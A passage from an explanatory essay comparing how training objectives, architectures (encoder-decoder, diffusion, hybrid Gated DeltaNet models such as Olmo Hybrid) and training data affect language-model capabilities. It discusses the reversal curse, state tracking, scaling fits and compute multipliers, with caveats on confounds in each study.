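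The ranking changed after fine-tuning on 13 billion tokens of varied tasks phrased as instructions. The encoder-decoder with masked pretraining was now best, and the two-way decoder with masked pretraining came a close second on the broad set but was well behind on the other. Masked pretraining had computed its loss on less than a fifth of the tokens. The two worst models were the encoder-decoder with prefix pretraining and the causal decoder with masked pretraining, so neither the encoder-decoder design nor the masked objective was enough by itself.

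Wang and colleagues also converted trained decoders from one objective to the other by switching the attention mask and continuing training on more web text. A next-token model needed 30 per cent as many tokens as a two-way decoder trained from scratch to reach a given masked loss. In the other direction, a masked model needed 63 per cent as many tokens as a next-token model trained from scratch to reach a given next-token loss. Much of what the models had learned was evidently useful under both objectives, as we would expect if the data determine what a model becomes.

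But the later objective still affected the result. Wang and colleagues compared models that had each processed 219 billion tokens before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, a model that had switched from next-token prediction to the masked objective for the last 51 billion tokens did clearly better than one that had used next-token prediction throughout. Switching the attention mask only for fine-tuning made no meaningful difference.

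### Encoder-decoders in 2025

Most developers nevertheless settled on decoder-only models. In *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) attribute this largely to the success of the GPT models rather than to any proven weakness of encoder-decoders. Their team at Google DeepMind updated the encoder-decoder with recent techniques and trained both designs at sizes from about 150 million to 8 billion parameters, each on 1.6 trillion tokens. The decoder-only models used next-token prediction and the encoder-decoders used the prefix objective, so the encoder-decoders computed their loss on only half of the text.

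At equal parameter counts, the decoder-only models predicted held-out text better than the encoder-decoders. At equal training computation, the gap nearly disappeared, although the decoder-only models kept an advantage at larger budgets. Before fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter encoder-decoder did far worse on tasks than the 4-billion-parameter decoder-only model, even though the two predicted text about equally well. So similar loss does not guarantee similar abilities, at least between models that still have a lot left to learn from the data.

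Fine-tuning on instructions again closed most of the difference. The encoder-decoders matched or beat decoder-only models of the same size on average across 13 tasks, and needed less computation to produce an answer. They did much better on a test of whether one statement follows from another, and worse on school science questions. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the decoder-only models had looked better before fine-tuning mainly because their pretraining objective resembled the tests, not because they were more capable. The models differed in both architecture and objective, so this comparison cannot show which caused the early gap.

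Another experiment better isolates the effect of the attention mask. Zhang and colleagues gave the decoder-only models two-way attention over the input during fine-tuning, and performance rose substantially. Wang and colleagues had found no benefit from the same change. The newer models may have had more time to adapt to the new mask, because they were fine-tuned for 190,000 steps, compared with 10,000 in the older study. This is a guess, and other differences between the studies could also explain the disagreement.

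### Next-token prediction against diffusion

Diffusion is the main current alternative to next-token training for models that write text. Vicentino (2026) compared the two in *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models*, using 50 million tokens of simple children's stories. (Autoregressive models generate each token from the ones before it.) Both transformers had 12 layers of the same width and trained on the same hardware for 20,000 steps, or between six and seven passes through the stories. Diffusion training took only 4.7 per cent longer.

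The next-token model learned faster, but its loss on held-out stories was lowest at step 14,000 and then rose, a sign that it had begun to memorize its training text. The diffusion model's loss was still falling when training ended. The two losses measure different things, so we can compare how they change during training but not their values.

The models also wrote differently. Of 1,000 stories from the next-token model, 99.8 per cent began with "Once", and only 3.3 per cent had a five-word opening that no other story shared, compared with 93.4 per cent for the diffusion model. The diffusion model's stories contained more grammatical slips, and one reached "Once upon a time" only after some lines of dialogue. "Once upon a time" is the most likely opening in the training stories, so the greater variety does not mean that the diffusion model matched its data better.

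Part of the difference may come from how Vicentino sampled text from the models. The next-token model sampled only from its more probable words, whereas the diffusion model started at a setting that favours less probable ones and used a repetition penalty. The diffusion model also had 162.7 million parameters, compared with 123.6 million for the next-token model, and each model was trained only once. The experiment illustrates how the two objectives can lead to different tendencies on the same data, but it is weak evidence about the size of the difference.

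### Repeated training on scarce text

The slower memorization matters most when text is scarce and a developer has to train on it many times. Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, trained 100 models with each objective, using 25 to 100 million distinct tokens for up to 800 passes. The transformer was the same apart from the attention mask.

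After one pass over 100 million tokens, at the model size that earlier work recommends for a single pass, the diffusion model did much worse than the next-token model, with a loss of 10.65 against 7.07. When the data was repeated, the best next-token model reached a loss of 3.71 after 50 passes, and the best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500. The diffusion model also did better on most of the other tests. It scored 68.7 per cent on SciQ, a set of science questions, compared with 58.1 for the next-token model, but the two were level on a test of everyday physical reasoning.

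To find the cause, Prabhudesai and colleagues trained next-token models on the same texts with the tokens in several orders. Each additional order delayed memorization, and with 16 orders the loss came close to a diffusion model's. Hiding random input tokens while keeping the usual order did not help. They concluded that diffusion benefits from being trained to predict tokens in many orders, which has a similar effect to having more data.

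They also estimated how much computation diffusion needs before it overtakes. The threshold grows with the 2.174th power of the amount of distinct text, so doubling the text multiplies it by about 4.5. If this fit held for K2-Horizon's 15.1 trillion pretraining tokens, and all of them were distinct, the threshold would be about 10^31 arithmetic operations. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that model's pretraining used no more than 3.4 × 10^25. The fit rests on far smaller datasets, so the exact figure is unreliable, but diffusion clearly has the advantage when text is scarce and computation is plentiful.

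*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on the advantage even there. Prabhudesai and colleagues had trained both kinds of model with the same weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step and so discourages memorization. Xu, Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on 100 million distinct tokens with much stronger weight decay. The table gives the loss on held-out text for three model sizes.

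| Training | 140 million parameters | 257 million | 664 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token, standard weight decay (0.1) | 3.95 | 3.88 | 3.82 |
| Diffusion, standard weight decay (0.1) | 3.65 | 3.60 | 3.68 |
| Next-token, strong weight decay (0.8 to 1.6) | 3.47 | 3.42 | 3.37 |
| Diffusion, strong weight decay (0.8 to 1.6) | 3.58 | 3.48 | 3.39 |

At the middle size, diffusion's loss was 0.28 lower than next-token training's with the standard setting, but 0.06 higher with the strong setting. The diffusion figure is an upper bound on the model's true loss, so Xu and colleagues call the two comparable. They also tuned the learning rate and the number of passes only for the next-token models, which may have put diffusion at a disadvantage. Even so, most of the earlier gap seems to have come from a setting that suited next-token training poorly. Comparing two objectives under identical settings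 isn't fair if they need different settings.

Some of the benefit survived. Xu and colleagues kept next-token prediction and strong weight decay, and added a second next-token loss on a copy of each text with random words hidden. This lowered the loss of a model with 1.4 billion parameters from 3.347 to 3.317, and it helped at all five sizes they tried. They estimate that it helped about as much as training on 1.3 times as much distinct text. The most striking gain on other tests was 10 points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but the score only rose from 45 to 55 per cent, and guessing gives 50.

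A developer can also train one network on both objectives at once. Samuel and Charpentier (2025), in *Dual-Objective Language Models*, minimized the combined loss

L = α L_next-token + (1 − α) L_diffusion

with the same weights for both parts. Only the input and the attention mask changed between them. They trained 50 models of 470 million parameters, each on 32 billion tokens in total, and varied both α and the number of times the text was repeated. In the results below, 0 means guessing and 100 a perfect score, averaged over nine tests that the models took as ordinary next-token models.

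| Passes over the text | Next-token only | Best mixture | Share of next-token training in that mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.1 | 26.9 | 63/64 |
| 32 | 22.0 | 23.9 | 3/4 |
| 128 | 9.4 | 19.1 | 1/8 |

Samuel and Charpentier used the standard weight decay of 0.1, so stronger weight decay might remove some of the gap at 128 passes.

Another result from the same experiments holds without heavy repetition of the training data. When Samuel and Charpentier tested the models with two-way attention, those that had spent a small share of their training on diffusion beat those trained only on diffusion. Next-token training had evidently taught the network a lot that helped it fill in blanks. Most of the mixed models also gained more than a percentage point when they read the prompt with two-way attention and then wrote the answer left to right, although no stage of training had combined the two.

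Training a diffusion model with a causal mask also separates the effect of the attention mask from that of the objective. Samuel and Charpentier report that Xue and colleagues did this in 2025 and concluded that masked diffusion alone is a suboptimal objective for language.

### The reversal curse

Some failures of language models result from what the objective trained the network to do, even though they look like defects of the network itself. In the reversal curse, a well-known example described by Berglund and colleagues, models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A".

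Suppose that the training text contains the invented sentence "Mira Voss composed Northern Tides". Next-token training raises the probability of "Northern Tides" after "Mira Voss composed". To answer "Who composed Northern Tides?", the model needs a high probability for "Mira Voss" after a mention of the piece. Probability theory connects the two directions:

p(A | B) = p(B | A) p(A) / p(B)

A system could work out the answer by applying this rule to every composer it had learned about. But the loss on that sentence contains only p(B | A), so it doesn't reward the network for getting p(A | B) right.

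The transformer can represent the reverse fact. If the training text also included "Northern Tides is a work by Mira Voss", the ordinary next-token loss would train the missing direction without any change to the network. And if a user puts the original sentence in the prompt, the position that produces the answer can use both names. So the failure comes from training with an objective that predicts in one direction on data that state the fact in one order.

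Diffusion training sometimes hides "Mira Voss" and leaves the rest of the sentence visible, which directly trains the network to recover the composer from the piece. This requires two-way attention. Prabhudesai and colleagues' shuffled orders avoid that requirement by letting a causal network process the piece before the composer. In both cases, though, the network learns to complete the original sentence. Whether it can also use the fact to answer a differently worded question about the composer has to be tested separately.

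## What changes when the architecture changes and the data stay the same

An attention layer keeps a vector for every earlier token and can draw on any of them. A recurrent layer carries forward a state of fixed size, which it updates token by token. Models built from either kind of layer can train on the same text with the same next-token loss, so comparing them can isolate the effect of the architecture. In theory, each kind should have trouble with a different task.

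### Tracking a changing state

Suppose a short program gives the variables a, b, c, d and e the values 0 to 4 and then swaps pairs of them. If it swaps a with c and then a with b, a holds 1, but if it makes those swaps in the opposite order, a holds 2. To predict the number that follows "a ==", a model has to combine the swaps in the right order, which is an example of state tracking.

Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Olmo Hybrid* why transformers have trouble with long lists of swaps. Attention adds up information from many positions, and the sum does not fully reflect the order of the swaps. Successive layers can apply the swaps in order, but the network has a fixed number of layers. An efficient network might merge neighbouring swaps in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on. That takes 6 rounds for 64 swaps and 10 for 1,024, so a long enough list needs more rounds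 than any fixed number of layers can carry out.

The claim that no fixed-depth transformer can track swaps of five objects over arbitrarily long inputs depends on a conjecture. Fixed-depth transformers can solve only problems in TC⁰, a class solvable by fixed-depth circuits. Tracking the swaps is among the hardest problems in NC¹, a class whose circuits may get deeper as the input gets longer. Complexity theorists generally assume that NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, but nobody has proved it.

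The theorem concerns lists of every length. A network with dozens of layers has enough of them, in principle, to merge any list of swaps that would fit in its input. So when a transformer fails on a short list, the cause may be what training finds rather than what the architecture permits. Merrill and colleagues trained small models on this task with up to 128 swaps. The transformer's accuracy fell quickly as the list grew, while a recurrent network stayed almost perfect. (Writing out the values after each swap would ease the limit.)

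### Exact recall

Now suppose the program contains a list of m bits and later reads the one at position 36. Attention can look up that position directly. A recurrent network has to store the whole list in its state, because the program could read any of the bits later.

A state that holds s bits can distinguish at most 2^s lists, but there are 2^m possible lists. If m is greater than s, at least two different lists leave the network in the same state. Those lists differ at some position, and when the program looks up that position, the network gives the same answer for both, so one answer is wrong no matter how the network was trained.

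In Merrill and colleagues' experiments, the recurrent network found the right bit 83 per cent of the time in lists of 64 bits and 68 per cent of the time in lists of 128, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The transformer was nearly perfect. A state of hundreds or thousands of numbers can hold 128 bits, so the recurrent network probably failed well before it reached the theoretical limit.

### A layer that can swap

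Not every recurrent layer can track swaps. Some designs that are easy to train in parallel, including Mamba, have the same theoretical limit as transformers. Merrill and colleagues used a layer called Gated DeltaNet, whose state is a matrix S. At each token, the layer computes

S_t = α_t S_(t−1) (I − 2β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + v_t k_tᵀ

where k_t is a key of length 1, v_t is the value to store under that key, and I is the identity matrix. The number α_t, between 0 and 1, determines how much of the old state the layer keeps, and β_t, also between 0 and 1, determines how strongly it changes what it had stored under the same key. The layer reads from its state by multiplying it by a query vector.

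If β_t is 0.5, the bracket erases whatever the layer had stored under the key, and the last term writes the new value. As β_t approaches 1, the bracket reverses the sign of the old content. With the key (1, −1)/√2, this swaps the pair (3, 7) to (7, 3). The factor of 2 gives the matrix a negative eigenvalue, and without it the layer can erase but can't swap. When Merrill and colleagues removed that factor, the recurrent network's accuracy on 128 swaps fell to 22 per cent, about the same as guessing among five values.

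A hybrid model, which combines recurrent layers with attention, can do more than a model with only one of them. Suppose a program swaps variables and then uses one of them as a position in a list of bits. A hybrid can track the swaps with its recurrent layers and look up the bit with attention. For long enough inputs, a pure transformer fails to track the swaps, and a pure recurrent network fails to store the list. In the experiments, the hybrid was essentially perfect at every length tested, while the other two got worse as the inputs grew.

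### Olmo Hybrid against Olmo 3

These programs are artificial, so they don't show whether a hybrid would be a better language model. To find out, Merrill's team at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) trained Olmo Hybrid, a hybrid version of its transformer Olmo 3. Both models have about 7 billion parameters and were trained on about 6 trillion tokens. Olmo Hybrid repeats a pattern of three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one attention layer.

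The recurrent Gated DeltaNet layers replaced Olmo 3's sliding-window attention layers, which make up three quarters of the model and draw only on the most recent 4,096 tokens. The experiment therefore compares recurrence with short-range attention in those layers, while both models keep full attention in the remaining quarter. While the model runs, a Gated DeltaNet layer stores about 0.55 million numbers, compared with 8.4 million for a sliding-window layer.

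Olmo Hybrid reached the same accuracy as Olmo 3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49 per cent fewer training tokens, and the same loss on held-out web text with 35 per cent fewer. The two models trained at about the same speed, so the reductions in computation were similar. The table gives scores at the end of pretraining and after mid-training.

| Test | Olmo 3, pretrained | Olmo Hybrid, pretrained | Olmo 3, mid-trained | Olmo Hybrid, mid-trained |
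|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 23.3 | 27.0 | 59.8 | 61.2 |
| Code | 19.6 | 17.1 | 32.1 | 32.9 |
| Multiple choice, science | 64.0 | 67.4 | 67.3 | 70.9 |
| Multiple choice, other subjects | 71.9 | 75.5 | 78.2 | 81.3 |
| General question answering | 68.5 | 66.8 | 71.3 | 73.6 |
| LBPP (programming) | 6.3 | 2.9 | 17.8 | 17.7 |
| DeepMind Mathematics | 15.7 | 13.2 | 23.8 | 23.7 |

After pretraining, the hybrid was worse at code, general question answering and the two tests in the last rows, which Ai2 had not used while developing Olmo 3. Mid-training removed most of these deficits. The hybrid's clearest lasting gains were on multiple-choice questions.

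On RULER, a test of finding and using information in long inputs, the hybrid scored lower than Olmo 3 at 4,000 tokens (92.8 against 95.8) but higher at 64,000 (76.9 against 70.9). Both models used the same method, YaRN, to adapt to long inputs. With another method, DroPE, which removes the transformer's explicit encoding of word positions, the hybrid scored 85.0 at 64,000 tokens. The 14.1-point lead that Merrill and colleagues emphasize therefore reflects both a new architecture and a new adaptation method. They suggest that DroPE suits hybrids because recurrent layers already carry information about word order. If so, part of the gain comes from combining the two, but the comparison does not include Olmo 3 with DroPE.

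Post-training gave mixed results. After supervised fine-tuning and a stage of training on pairs of better and worse answers, the hybrid still led Olmo 3 on MMLU (73.6 against 69.1) and on AlpacaEval, a test of chat responses (56.3 against 43.3). But it scored only 10.1 on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, against 23.5 for Olmo 3, and it was 12 points behind on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. A stronger base model therefore doesn't necessarily become a stronger assistant under the same later training. These results don't show that hybrids are bad at long reasoning, because Ai2 had developed most of the training recipe for Olmo 3 and the hybrid's scores also depended heavily on settings in the software that ran it.

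### The data were not quite the same

The 7-billion-parameter comparison is confounded because Olmo Hybrid used the improved mixture of training text that Ai2 had prepared for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, not the one that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 had used. Ai2's *Introducing Olmo Hybrid* mentions the improved mixture but still attributes the efficiency gains to the architecture.

The pretraining runs also had different learning-rate schedules, and the hybrid used a batch twice as large in mid-training. Merrill and colleagues report that an early trial on the old mixture showed similar trends near the start of training. This makes it less likely that the data explain the whole gain, but we can't tell how much of the 49 per cent saving the data explain.

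A set of smaller runs avoids the problem. Merrill and colleagues trained transformers, pure Gated DeltaNet networks and hybrids at seven sizes, from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, on identical data with the same optimizer settings. They measured the loss after five amounts of training, which gave 35 measurements per design. They also tried other designs. The table gives the average error on tests of mathematics, code and question answering, in bits per byte of text (lower is better).

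| Design | About 760 million parameters | About 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.747 | 0.682 |
| Gated DeltaNet only | 0.722 | 0.677 |
| Mamba-2 only | 0.750 | 0.718 |
| Hybrid with Gated DeltaNet | 0.717 | 0.669 |
| Hybrid with Mamba-2 | 0.732 | 0.698 |
| Hybrid with Gated DeltaNet, no negative eigenvalues | 0.714 | 0.667 |

The Gated DeltaNet hybrid beat the transformer at all seven sizes, so the new architecture can help without better data. The sizes are nominal, however, and the designs compared at each size had somewhat different numbers of parameters. The choice of recurrent layer also matters. The Mamba-2 hybrid beat the transformer at the smaller size in the table but lost to it at the larger one.

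The theory doesn't easily explain the last row. The layer had failed at tracking swaps without negative eigenvalues, but a hybrid built from that weaker version predicted text just as well as the standard version. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge this and note that some other property of Gated DeltaNet may explain the gain, or that the weaker version may have theoretical advantages nobody has identified yet. Training stability may also explain the gain, because the large hybrid had fewer sudden jumps in gradient size during training than Olmo 3.

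### What the scaling fits can support

To estimate how the difference would change with size, Merrill and colleagues fitted a standard formula to each design's losses:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both, and the other four quantities determine how quickly the loss approaches E as N and D grow.

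When all five quantities were free to vary, the uncertainty ranges were wide and largely overlapped, and Ai2 says the differences were not statistically conclusive. The fit predicts that at 10²² arithmetic operations the hybrid's loss would be 0.042 lower than the transformer's, but the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.14 lower to 0.06 higher. The same fit projects that hybrids need 1.3 times fewer tokens at 1 billion parameters and 1.9 times fewer at 70 billion. The 70-billion figure is a long extrapolation, because the largest models in the fit had about 1 billion parameters.

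Merrill and colleagues then fixed both exponents at 0.22 for every design and fitted the rest again. B was now 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer, and the uncertainty ranges did not overlap. To bring the data term B/D^b down to the same value, the transformer would need

(94.9 / 83.7)^(1/0.22) ≈ 1.8

times as many tokens. A small exponent makes this figure very sensitive to B. If we take the hybrid's highest plausible B (87.1) and the transformer's lowest (88.7), the factor is only about 1.1. The result also assumes that architecture has no effect on the exponents. The free fit gave no clear sign of such an effect, but it was too imprecise to rule one out.

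The formula predicted the losses of the finished models fairly well. Its largest error was about 0.03, for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3. But the gap between the two 7-billion-parameter models was also about 0.03, so the formula may not be accurate enough to compare designs far beyond the sizes it was fitted to.

### Which words each design predicts better

An average loss can hide differences in the kinds of words a model predicts well. Li and Merrill (2026), in *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, gave Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid the same passages and computed, for each token,

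gap = log p_hybrid − log p_transformer

A positive gap means that the hybrid gave the actual token a higher probability.

The average gap was 0.038 for content words, such as nouns, verbs and adjectives, and 0.024 for function words, such as "the" and "of". The hybrid therefore gave the correct word about 3.9 per cent more probability when it was a content word and 2.4 per cent more when it was a function word. The difference persisted after Li and Merrill controlled for factors including how common and how difficult the words were.

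The hybrid's advantage was smaller for closing brackets than for opening ones in prose, code and markup. It also almost disappeared when a token completed a long phrase that had already appeared in the passage. Ai2's *Which tokens does a hybrid model predict better?* (2026) attributes both results to attention's strength at retrieving earlier text, which helps a model match a closing bracket to its opening one and copy a repeated phrase.

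Content words often depend on what has happened in a passage. In Li and Merrill's example, John hands Mary a book and the text continues "Mary grabbed her". "Reading glasses" becomes more likely because Mary now has the book, although the phrase has not occurred before. Content words also leave more room for improvement. If the grammar leaves only two possible words, better knowledge of the context can lower the loss by at most log 2, or 0.69. With 10,000 possible words, the maximum reduction is 9.2.

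Li and Merrill tested this explanation with artificial passages that placed 32 to 1,024 tokens between a clue and the word it determined. The hybrid was better at choosing the right pronoun for a person in a given role and at remembering which of two entities had a given attribute. At some distances, the transformer chose the wrong entity more often than chance. The transformer was better at closing an open bracket or tag at every distance. So the hybrid's advantage depends on how a model has to use the clue as well as on how far back the clue is.

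Li and Merrill describe the two large models as closely matched in their data mixture, which ignores the confound described above. A different mixture could easily improve the prediction of nouns more than that of function words. Li and Merrill also found the pattern in Merrill and colleagues' matched 1-billion-parameter runs, which is better evidence that the architecture caused it. In those runs, the hybrid's advantage over the transformer was never more than about 0.06 over all tokens, but it reached about 0.12 on the kinds of content words where the large hybrid had led most, with repeated phrases excluded.

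### Shared stages of learning

Networks with different architectures may still learn in much the same order. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) trained a transformer (Pythia), a state-space model (Mamba) and a recurrent network (RWKV) on the same web text in the same order. They trained each design six times from different starting weights and saved 73 versions of every model during training.

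They then compared the models' predictions with word frequencies and n-gram probabilities from the training text. N-gram probabilities measure how often a word follows the previous one, two, three or four words. After "the kettle boiled", a model that had learned only word frequencies would favour common words such as "the", while one that had learned longer n-grams would favour "over".

All three designs went through the same stages. Their predictions first came to resemble word frequencies, then n-grams of increasing length, and then stabilized. From step 80 of 4,000 onwards, the log probabilities that any two of these models gave to the same words had a correlation of at least 0.93, even when their architectures differed. Other transformers, ranging from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, went through the same stages with different timing, though many were trained on a different collection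 of text.

Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the task of predicting the next word may be the largest, perhaps decisive, influence on these stages. One reason to think so is that word frequencies are easy to learn and lower the loss on every sentence, whereas longer patterns are rarer and take more examples to learn. The stages persisted across architectures, but every model in the study was trained on next-token prediction, so the study didn't test how a different objective would affect them.

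The agreement also allows for differences between the models. A correlation of 0.93 means that one model's log probabilities account for about 86 per cent of the variation in the other's. Much of that agreement arises because some words are far more common than others. An average gap of 0.04 on content words, like the one between the Olmo models, would barely affect the correlation.

The Mamba and RWKV models had fewer than 170 million parameters and were trained on about 2 billion tokens, roughly one three-thousandth of what Olmo Hybrid was trained on. Late in training, the simple statistics explained less of the larger transformers' predictions, and those models began to do better than small ones on standard tests. Any lasting difference between architectures would most likely appear at that stage, but the Mamba and RWKV runs stopped too early to show it.

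### Similar representations before any training

Researchers also compare the vectors inside networks. "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that different networks converge on similar representations as they grow, because they all model the same reality. If true, this would support the view that data determine what a model becomes.

A common measure of similarity is centred kernel alignment (CKA). Researchers give two networks the same n inputs and record one vector per input from each. These form the rows of two matrices X and Y, centred so that every column averages zero. Then

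CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is 1 when the two networks arrange the inputs in the same pattern, so that inputs which are close together in one network are equally close in the other, up to an overall change of scale. The vectors themselves can point in completely different directions.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) applied this measure to language models from eight families, using 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. Trained models had an average similarity of 0.612, while the same designs with random weights scored 0.864.

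So a high score by itself is no evidence that training on similar data made two networks similar. To interpret a score such as 0.85 between two trained models, we need to know what the same networks would have scored untrained. Usama and Chang attribute the high scores of untrained networks to features that transformers share, such as the causal mask. The inputs probably contribute too, because even a network with random weights tends to give similar vectors to texts that share many tokens. Two untrained networks can therefore arrange the same problems in similar ways.

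The claim that training makes models less alike is less certain. Elsewhere in the same paper, trained models score between 0.83 and 0.90, with no explanation in the main text of why these figures differ from 0.612. Similarity also varies with depth, averaging 0.875 in earlier layers and 0.274 in later ones. A fall in CKA doesn't prove that two models learned different things, because they could store the same facts in differently shaped patterns.

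Similar vectors don't guarantee similar behaviour either. Pairs of models had more similar vectors on problems where they gave different answers (0.951) than on problems where they gave the same answer (0.906). Usama and Chang also trained a simple classifier to predict from one model's vectors whether its answer would be correct, then applied it to other models. It was right 66 per cent of the time, only slightly better than always guessing the more common outcome (63 per cent). Deleting the information that the classifier used changed between 1.5 and 5.5 per cent of the models' answers, so whatever the models shared here had little effect on their answers.

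All of these models are transformers, so the study doesn't compare architectures. A fairer test would be to train a transformer and a recurrent network on the same text and measure how similar they become. Two baselines would be needed for comparison, the similarity of the same two networks before training and the similarity of two trained transformers that differ only in their starting weights. If the transformer and the recurrent network were as similar as the two transformers, and clearly more similar than before training, that would be evidence that the data had produced a common representation.

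### The same result sooner, or a different result

Olmo Hybrid matches Olmo 3's MMLU score with half the data, but it may be learning the same things faster. A better architecture would then save computation without changing what the model eventually becomes, as Betker's view implies. If the hybrid learned everything faster by the same factor, every measure should show the same saving. But the saving was 49 per cent on MMLU and 35 per cent on web text, and the hybrid was still behind on code at the end of pretraining. The different data mixture might explain this unevenness, so comparing the large models can't show whether the architecture changes what a model learns or only how fast it learns.

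The matched 1-billion-parameter runs are more informative. Late in training, the transformer and the pure recurrent network had roughly the same average loss on the same data. Li and Merrill found that the recurrent network better predicted content words outside repeated phrases. On tokens that completed a repeated five-token sequence, the recurrent network's loss was 0.10 to 0.20 higher, which means that the transformer gave the correct token 11 to 22 per cent more probability. At that stage of training, the architecture had affected which tokens each model predicted well.

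More training might remove such differences. Merrill and colleagues describe two possibilities with a simplified model in which text consists of many separate tasks, some of which an architecture can't express. Let ε be the share of such tasks and L₀ the loss before any learning. Learning a task lowers the loss on it by Δ if the network can express the task and by Δ′ if it can't. The loss that remains after unlimited training is

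E = L₀ − (1 − ε)Δ − εΔ′

Suppose that L₀ is 4, Δ is 2 and one network cannot express a tenth of the tasks. If Δ′ is only 1, that network's loss never falls below 2.1, whereas a network that could express every task would reach 2.0. If Δ′ is also 2, because the limited network can learn to approximate the common cases of a task given enough examples, both networks reach 2.0, but the limited one takes longer.

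The scaling fits showed no clear difference in E, so Merrill and colleagues think the second case matches their data better, though more precise estimates could change this. Even if the average losses eventually matched, a transformer might learn to handle the few swaps in ordinary code and still fail on a list of 1,000 swaps. Lists that long are too rare in the training text to affect the average loss.

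## How much progress came from data and how much from model design

An architecture that only speeds up learning still saves computation, and better data can too. Researchers therefore measure both kinds of improvement by the computation they save, and try to estimate how much of the field's progress came from each.

### The compute multiplier

A compute multiplier measures how much less computation a new training method needs to match an old one. If the old method needs 100 units of computation to reach a certain score and the new method needs 25, the multiplier is 4. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the multiplier as a function f of the old method's budget C, such that the new method with a budget of C/f(C) performs as well as the old method with C. To measure it, researchers train models at several budgets with each method,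 plot performance against computation, and compare the budgets at which the two curves reach the same level. Olmo Hybrid's 49 per cent saving on MMLU corresponds to a multiplier of about 2.

How much progress is credited to data or to model design depends on how performance is measured. Loss on held-out text is a precise measure, but it tends to be lower when the text resembles the model's training data. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports average losses on the company's own code of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. It also warns that this measure is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what they were trained on. A lower loss on code could come from a better network or from more code in the training data. Scores on tests of ability partly avoid this problem, but they are noisier.

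*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 published evaluations from 2012 to 2023 to estimate how fast training methods had improved. The computation needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months (90 per cent interval, 2 to 22 months). Gundlach and colleagues put the total improvement at a factor of 22,000. This estimate did not separate the effect of better networks from that of better text, so better data could count as algorithmic progress.

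Ho has since written, in a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, that "algorithmic progress" is probably a misnomer. He also concedes that his model wrongly assumed every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time. According to a critique by Parker Whitfill, correcting this could reduce the estimated growth rate to as little as a ninth of its original value.

### Millidge's case for data

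Beren Millidge, a machine learning researcher, argued in 2025 that much of what is called algorithmic progress is progress in data. His main example compares Meta's Llama 2 with Alibaba's later model Qwen3, which does far better on tests even though he describes their architectures and training setups as practically identical. Millidge attributes nearly all of the difference to Qwen3's data, which was more plentiful and included large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. He considers data better when it is closer to the tasks that people measure, and he expects that Llama 2 would do better than Qwen3 on obscure forum posts from 2008, which nobody tests.

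In *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), Millidge explains why the mixture of text could matter so much. A network learns common patterns first and rare ones later. Web text contains far more gossip and forum chatter than research mathematics, so a model trained on it needs a lot of capacity and training before it learns much mathematics. Suppose mathematics makes up 1 per cent of a corpus and a developer raises its share to 10 per cent. A tenth of the training then covers the same amount of mathematics. If no other text helped on a mathematics test, the new mixture would have a multiplier of 10 on that test, though the model would probably do worse on gossip.

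The comparison between Qwen3 and Llama 2 does not isolate data quality, because Qwen3 was also trained on more data, and training a model of the same size on more text takes more computation. Epoch AI considers Millidge's argument the best one for the data explanation but doubts that data fully accounts for the progress, because some studies that tried to exclude synthetic data still found very rapid progress.

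Millidge acknowledged that he had no detailed evidence and proposed an experiment in which researchers would train a 2022 model design and a 2025 model design on both 2022 data and 2025 data, with computation held fixed. He expected the datasets to account for most of the gain.

### Seven recipes and seven corpora

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, and J. Han published a larger version of this experiment on 8 September 2026. Patel already favoured the data explanation. He had argued in *The sample efficiency black hole* that rivals catch up with leading models quickly because they can copy data by querying a public model but can't see its training tricks. This is weak evidence for the data explanation, since rivals can also adopt published designs, and the experiment tests that explanation more directly.

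Patel and Han chose one openly published model recipe and one public corpus for each year from 2019 to 2025. A recipe included the architecture, the optimizer, the starting weights and the learning-rate schedule, so the "model" side of the experiment covers more than architecture. The recipes ran from GPT-2's to OLMo 2's. The first corpus, OpenWebText, contained about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The last, UltraFineWeb, contained text that a trained classifier had selected from much larger web scrapes as likely to improve a model.

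They trained combinations of recipes and corpora from scratch at five compute budgets, from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. Every run used the same tokenizer, maximum input length and batch size. At each budget, they varied the number of parameters to find the best balance between model size and amount of training text. They tested the models on OLMES, a collection of ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple choice. The table gives the compute multipliers. The six-year figure for the joint change is calculated from the annual rate.

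| What changed between 2019 and 2025 | Multiplier per year | Multiplier over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Model recipe | 1.24 | 3.7 |
| Corpus | 1.51 | 12.0 |
| Both together | 1.57 | About 15 |

The multiplier for data is 3.2 times the multiplier for models, but on a logarithmic scale, where successive savings add, the data gain is only about 1.9 times the model gain.

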